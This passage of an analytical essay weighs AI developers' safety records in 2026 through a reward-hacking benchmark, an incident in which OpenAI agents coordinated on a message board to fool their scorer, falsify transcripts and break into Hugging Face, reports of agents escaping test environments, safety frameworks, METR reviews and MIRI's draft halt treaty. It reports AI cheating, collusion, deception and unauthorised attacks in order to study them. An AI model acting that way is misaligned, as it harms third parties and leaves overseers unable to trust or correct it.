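Yudkowsky distrusts reasoning of this kind. When Amber says that she might as well assume Coral is wrong, because otherwise she cannot win, Coral replies that a person could perhaps get away with that once in a lifetime, but people who do it whenever they feel cornered soon end up planning for a world that does not exist. In the 2022 essay he added that when engineers are wrong about something fundamental, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than flying further.

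These are fair objections to planning as though the hopeful case were true, but they are weaker against someone who gives it a 10 per cent weight and takes the average. That weight has to be honest and more than a token. If the chance that 4 would be enough is one in a thousand, the step is worth only about 0.07 of a point, hardly more than before. The argument therefore needs real doubt about Yudkowsky's picture, and his disagreement with researchers such as Irving and Karnofsky seems a good enough reason to have some. The argument does not count against a halt, because anyone who is unsure how governments will behave should value work on a halt more highly for the same reason.

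### Gray Swan's cheating test

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. The reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

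The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Anthropic and for the two worst models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
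| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are large differences on a test that the developers did not run, and they are evidence against the view that all companies produce equally unruly models. But Anthropic's best models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best, although CA23 took it as obvious that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

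Google's models vary so much that it is hard to speak of a company's level of care. The cheating rates of Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by almost 55 percentage points, compared with only 7 for Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the gap between Neon and Flash may reflect progress, since Flash belongs to an earlier generation. But Gray Swan's reports on Neon and Hydrogen are dated six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Google did not, or could not, do for every model it released that month what it did for Neon. A supporter who wants to reward good behaviour would do better to praise the training of a particular model than the company.

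The size of the gap also depends on the hazard. Gray Swan measures how often attempts to get help with biological weapons break a model's safeguards. Neon's rate is 6.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 2.9 per cent, a twofold difference, compared with a tenfold difference in the cheating test.

It is much less clear what these rates imply for superintelligence. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the idea that small misconduct is a sign of worse to come, which is one reason to take the rates seriously. The idea has some experimental support. In an Anthropic study from August, cited by InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If the idea is right, a developer that trains out the cheating may be removing a cause of worse behavior. But it may instead be teaching the model to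 cheat only where nobody is likely to notice, and a low cheating rate on a test doesn't show which has happened.

Even a low rate of cheating may be too high if a single act would kill everyone. On such a task, if runs are independent, a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without cheating, and a 0.03 per cent chance of getting through 1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats about one seventy-eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but either would almost certainly kill everyone within 1,000 such runs. For non-fatal harms, such as deleting another team's file, cheating one seventy-eighth as often means about one seventy-eighth as much damage. The tracker is therefore good evidence for the graded view about ordinary harms, but little evidence about the catastrophe MIRI has in mind.

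### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research work at its offices for six days to find out how the agents had behaved. They took no payment and published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

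On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that the investigators describe as highly persistent. OpenAI had mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that started looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but during this search some of them noticed signs of the others, and that evening one set up a message board.

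About 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Their main aim was to find a general way to fool the program that scored their work. They divided the labour, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group, and others put considerable pressure on them to do so. Wijk and colleagues think the board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

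This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records that would reveal how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part soon after finding it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

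The incident is weak evidence for comparing developers. No other company is known to have run the same test with the same faults, so it is unknown whether Claude or Gemini agents would have done the same. The incident does show that OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced developers, failed to isolate its agents and did not stop the attack for days. A few months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test. Someone who holds the graded view can read this as a company learning from a bad failure, but a defender of the threshold view can reply that a company may do very well on an ordinary test and still lose control of its agents when thousands of them run at once.

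The incident resulted from ordinary mistakes, and a company that checked that its tasks were solvable, or separated its agents properly, would probably have prevented this particular attack. That supports the graded view. But the agents' behaviour supports Yudkowsky's view, because they simultaneously looked for weaknesses in the scorer, the logs and the programs they were supposed to attack, and shared what they found. Layers of protection that would fail independently in an accident do not do so when 1,200 agents are working together to get past them.

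The agents were also far from superintelligent, which made the investigation possible. They wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts, and they spent much of their effort preparing for that check. At least 20 per cent of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some successful, small-scale falsification. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, and wherever they explained the tampering, they said it was meant to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI could therefore hand over more than a thousand transcripts in which the agents had written down what they were doing and why. A more capable group that wanted to deceive its developers might leave no such record, and the company would have less to learn from.

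### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other companies have had this problem too. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic and Meta have each reported that models escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). METR's report on frontier risks documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder notes. No other incident is known to have involved so many agents working together for so long.

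The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It counted any action that was out of scope or against the rules, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder reported that every frontier model tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a forbidden action and then carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

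The institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier. These counts are hard to interpret without the number of runs. Still, a ranking based on the Hugging Face attack would put Anthropic above OpenAI, while one based on these 19 actions would reverse the order.

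So the incidents give little help in choosing a developer to back. They show that the problem persists across quite different approaches to training, which suggests that no company has found a method that would make it safe. They are weaker evidence of how far the worst company is from the best. AISI warns that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect. If a developer halves the rate of cheating while the average damage from each case doubles, the total harm stays the same. On this view, care lowers the risk, but a company has to keep taking more of it just to stop the risk from rising.

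### What employees think of the unreleased models

Public tests cover models that companies have judged fit to release. Unreleased models are closer to the systems that worry MIRI, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the people who work on them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

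The report gives no reason to prefer either company, since employees of both have the same doubts. It is better evidence for outsiders than Gray Swan's results of where the leading developers stand in absolute terms, because employees see tests that nobody else sees and have doubts despite financial reasons to believe their own products are safe. But those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and they could doubt that a model is fit for release because it would help criminals too much, without expecting superintelligence to kill everyone.

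Some of the staff were considering keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents were part of an internal test and one of the models behind them was unreleased.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the concern does not come mainly from junior staff misunderstanding what they see. He also said that nobody can yet align such systems dependably, and that researchers have at best "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Amodei and Yudkowsky could both accept that assessment. For Amodei, a developer that puts more effort into such methods is worth having in the lead. Yudkowsky would ask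 what happens when a model becomes able to resist them, which tests of today's models cannot show.

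## Has pressure made developers more careful?

Even if each improvement in care lowers the risk, pressing developers for improvements makes sense only if they respond, and keep responding once safety slows them down or costs them money. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading companies adopted many new safety practices but gave up one important promise.

### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model gained a specified dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures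 fell behind.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it build better safeguards. In May 2025 it activated the third level, which includes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with such frameworks, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

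The safety frameworks that AI companies have published are the best evidence for Amodei's race to the top, though reputation was probably not the only motive. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks, so some presumably acted because ministers had asked. A company also gives up little by publishing a framework until it reaches one of its own thresholds and has to hold a model back.

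### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced an earlier version in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause alone. Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Alexander later made much the same case against stopping alone.

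The announcement also describes practical difficulties. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Laboratory trials could help settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end. The federal government had done little about safety. A company acting alone might also be unable to meet the later safety levels. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that nobody can currently protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

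Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for saying this openly but concludes that it has basically given up on hard commitments. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a disadvantage it expected, before any rival had forced the choice. This is a problem for anyone who is counting on the most careful developer to accept such disadvantages when they come.

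Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For an AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, and says a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

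An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

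Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is roughly the present situation by Amodei's account. A careless company at the frontier can therefore release the most careful one from its obligation to wait.

Other companies have made similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

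That is too harsh on Anthropic's policy. The company must still explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risk. If its reasoning relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must approve. But the policy now relies on the judgement of people inside or close to Anthropic instead of the rule in the old version.

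### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI took some of the most disruptive precautions of this period after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The reporter Deepa Seetharaman wrote that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks. OpenAI says that during that time it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded its monitoring. Some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of its Astra model stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI restarted one on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements.

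The company's written framework mattered too. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, its highest level of concern, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also began encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring all of its agents' actions and written reasoning, and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use a model.

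OpenAI took these measures and still released Astra to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release after concluding that it met the critical threshold. So OpenAI's framework led the company to sell a very dangerous capability with added protections.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model is better evidence of restraint. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. MIRI and Amodei would both consider these problems a serious reason to give up a finished product.

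It is hard to tell how much OpenAI sacrificed. Customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for its decision. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was about a month. Giving up a month is more careful than giving up nothing, but Yudkowsky assumed in his 2017 standard that a project would need at least a year.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

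The Future of Life Institute has published its index since 2024, so results can be roughly compared over time. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's grades are below, with an A worth 4.0 points and an F worth 0.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
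|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

According to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got the highest grade in the institute's 2024 assessment, a C. The other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all improved by winter 2025. Over the next six months, only Meta improved, and four of the eight companies graded both times got worse.

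Some of these drops in grade may be tiny. OpenAI needed 2.3 for a C+ and missed it by 0.02, while xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The reviewers also choose their own weights, so a different panel might rank the companies differently.

A larger problem is that reviewers depend on what companies disclose, because they use public documents and a survey that companies can choose not to answer. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, Anthropic's best domain, and only four concern existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Disclosure may also be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier companies are revealing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

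The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades cover Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment but not the Hugging Face attack or anything OpenAI did in response.

An overall grade can also rise while a company gets worse at what matters most. Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55 points. (Its official score is slightly higher, presumably because the institute averages the reviewers' scores before turning them into letters.) If Anthropic improved by one step in five domains, such as from a B- to a B, but its existential safety grade fell from D+ to F, its average would rise to about 2.62. A customer worried about today's harms might reasonably prefer Anthropic after these changes, but someone worried about extinction should not.

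Yudkowsky avoids this problem by requiring an adequate grade on every dimension, so better whistleblowing rules do not make up for having no workable plan to control a superintelligence. The index panel found the industry's attempts in the existential safety domain "entirely inadequate". The highest grade in its table is D+, although the accompanying text says C-.

### Evaluators without penalties

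Outside evaluators can examine more than public documents, and METR has done so at Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

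From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal benchmark scores and training data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

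The benchmarks alone give an uncertain estimate. METR's main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

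METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

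The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because, under the February version of Anthropic's policy, a factor of 2 made a model "highly capable". That label required an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and could bring the remaining promises to delay into force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its threshold for AI research by August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published,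 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks voluntary arrangements of this kind will fail. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors by noting that the government requires bank supervision and that banks fear large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply to join them, while evaluators on similar pay will depend on the industry's investors. He expects the relationship to resemble Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

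METR's record counts against part of Karpf's argument. It published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May and again in November, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Karpf is right about power, though. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests in the autumn, and METR had no way to make the company slow down if METR found a problem.

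Publishing evidence about how AI speeds up research may help rivals speed up theirs, which could make the race faster. A government official with a legal right to see the redacted evidence could act on it without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company, so Karpf's criticism applies better to the existing arrangement than to Amodei's later proposal.

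Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, which began with embedded evaluators. Companies made a more definite commitment through the White House: Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This sets deadlines for an accord they signed with President Trump in September, which includes companies that do not advertise their caution. But the accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

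### Which kinds of pressure worked

Developers responded fastest to accidents. OpenAI stopped much of its development within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and fixed the kinds of weakness that had allowed it. This supports the graded view for accidents that people survive, but not for the fatal first failure that MIRI expects.

Laws and government requests affect even companies that care little about their reputation for safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. One was xAI, whose framework earned a D, one of the company's two best domain grades. Yet the panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so a legal duty to publish a plan evidently does not ensure that a company has people to carry it out. The panel also complained that frameworks sometimes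 lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The effect of staff is harder to isolate. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's way of spreading good practices through recruits, but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. Resignations and employees' public warnings came before Anthropic postponed its pretraining run in November, but Amodei did not present the delay as a response to them.

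Investors may have pushed developers to be less careful. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers say Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promises to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

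The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They include Nate Soares of MIRI and Geoffrey Irving, who is much more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is, so people can agree with the statement without thinking alignment is nearly impossible. Signing it also doesn't imply that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. The organisers explain in the introduction that they single out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

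Anthropic had already used its February policy to answer the charge about pausing. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei conceded that the company had acted "imperfectly and made many mistakes", but said its record supports the overall strategy. Critics had spent weeks attacking the limits on state laws in Anthropic's draft bill before he opposed such limits in that essay, so they may have changed his mind. If so, criticizing the most careful developer achieved something that holding back would not have.

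The statement had no visible effect on investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than a thousand people had signed it by 24 November, but also that Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. They also describe new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. Large enough damages would give investors a financial reason to want developers to be more careful.

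### Safety measures and the speed of progress

Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first policy to the safeguards of its third safety level. If the next set takes as long and METR's central estimate holds, Anthropic's models will improve as much in those 20 months as they used to in 40. AI may speed up safety work too, but it helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is aligned. The later safeguards are also harder, and Anthropic may be unable to build them alone.

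Measurement is also falling behind. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. An if-then commitment depends on a reliable test of whether its condition has been met, and Anthropic has already found several of its thresholds too ambiguous for it to determine whether a model has crossed them.

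Developers have become more careful since 2023, but their models have advanced faster than their precautions. Pressure has worked best where the change required little sacrifice or was visible, or where an accident had just happened. It failed to preserve the one promise that would have required a company to stop and wait until its safeguards caught up. For someone who holds the graded view, this is a reason to put more effort into laws with penalties and less into encouraging good intentions. Anthropic gives some support to that choice in its own policy, where it states that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that can automate research.

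## Could a halt be agreed, enforced and ended?

A national law with penalties can bind developers that ignore voluntary promises, but not developers in other countries. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, written by Scher and colleagues, would bind those developers too. It has fifteen articles, with notes comparing them to past arms control agreements. Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to sign it soon and offered it as a goal to work towards.

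### The terms of MIRI's draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first these two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act only when all members agreed. A technical body under the council would track chips, approve training runs and keep a list of permitted training methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

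The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Above that, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the planned size of the run, and use only methods on the list. It would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Many such models are freely available online and nobody can recall them, but governments could still prevent large improvements to them. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

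Governments would have 120 days to find every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and admit inspectors, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

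Governments would ban or closely supervise research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes this monitoring more feasible than it sounds.

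Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and if the council agreed, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council's decisions must be unanimous, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To monitor these two countries, which matter most, the draft therefore relies heavily on their spying on each other and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

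Members could take "protective actions" against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including countries outside the agreement. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack, but it presumably could not condemn one by the United States or China because it needs unanimity.

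A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it could not then go back to frontier AI. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked on superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and would begin tracking chips. They would then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods together before the full agreement took effect. This gradual approach makes a halt easier to agree, but the early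 steps do not slow AI down, and the longer they take, the more chips there are to find, which makes the halt harder to enforce.

### What the limits would catch

In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed, so 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. The table extends their calculation to larger runs and to a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

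| Size of run (FLOP) | Under the draft | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 7 days | 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | Ban begins for existing models | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban begins for new models | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | Illegal | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | Illegal | 200 years | 12 days |

A university lab with 16 chips could break the reporting rule within about a week, but it would need two years to reach the level that is banned outright. A large data centre could reach that level in an afternoon. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large sites continuously, but might only need to check small ones occasionally.

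By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, on more than 10^25 FLOP each, over ten times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceed 10^24 FLOP. One of these is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. People could keep using all these models, but nobody could train another from scratch with that much compute. The draft would therefore freeze the frontier and stop most companies from catching up with it.

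Other proposals for international rules set much higher compute thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a shared reference band beginning at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, at least a hundred times the threshold in MIRI's ban. The band would identify the most powerful models so that governments could agree on rules for them, such as testing before deployment. It may be too high even for that purpose, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

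### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A government that wanted to cheat would have trouble hiding a large data centre because of the space and power it needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government that cheated would therefore prefer many small sites, which is one reason the draft bans research on spreading training across them.

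Better algorithms are a greater problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years into a halt would produce a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To keep capability from rising, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring now begins. Eventually ordinary home computers would be able to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those computers.

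This is why they would restrict research, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". A halt would also slow research without a rule against it, because researchers need chips for experiments and most would not break the law. But a few people with a new idea could do a lot of damage. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

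Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to restrain AI. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he gives improving algorithms as one of his biggest reasons to doubt that international restraint can work. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

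He also doubts that one government could ever be sure another had no secret research team. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no effective means of verification. Inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret algorithms project would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He concludes that a large coalition could use control of chips to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

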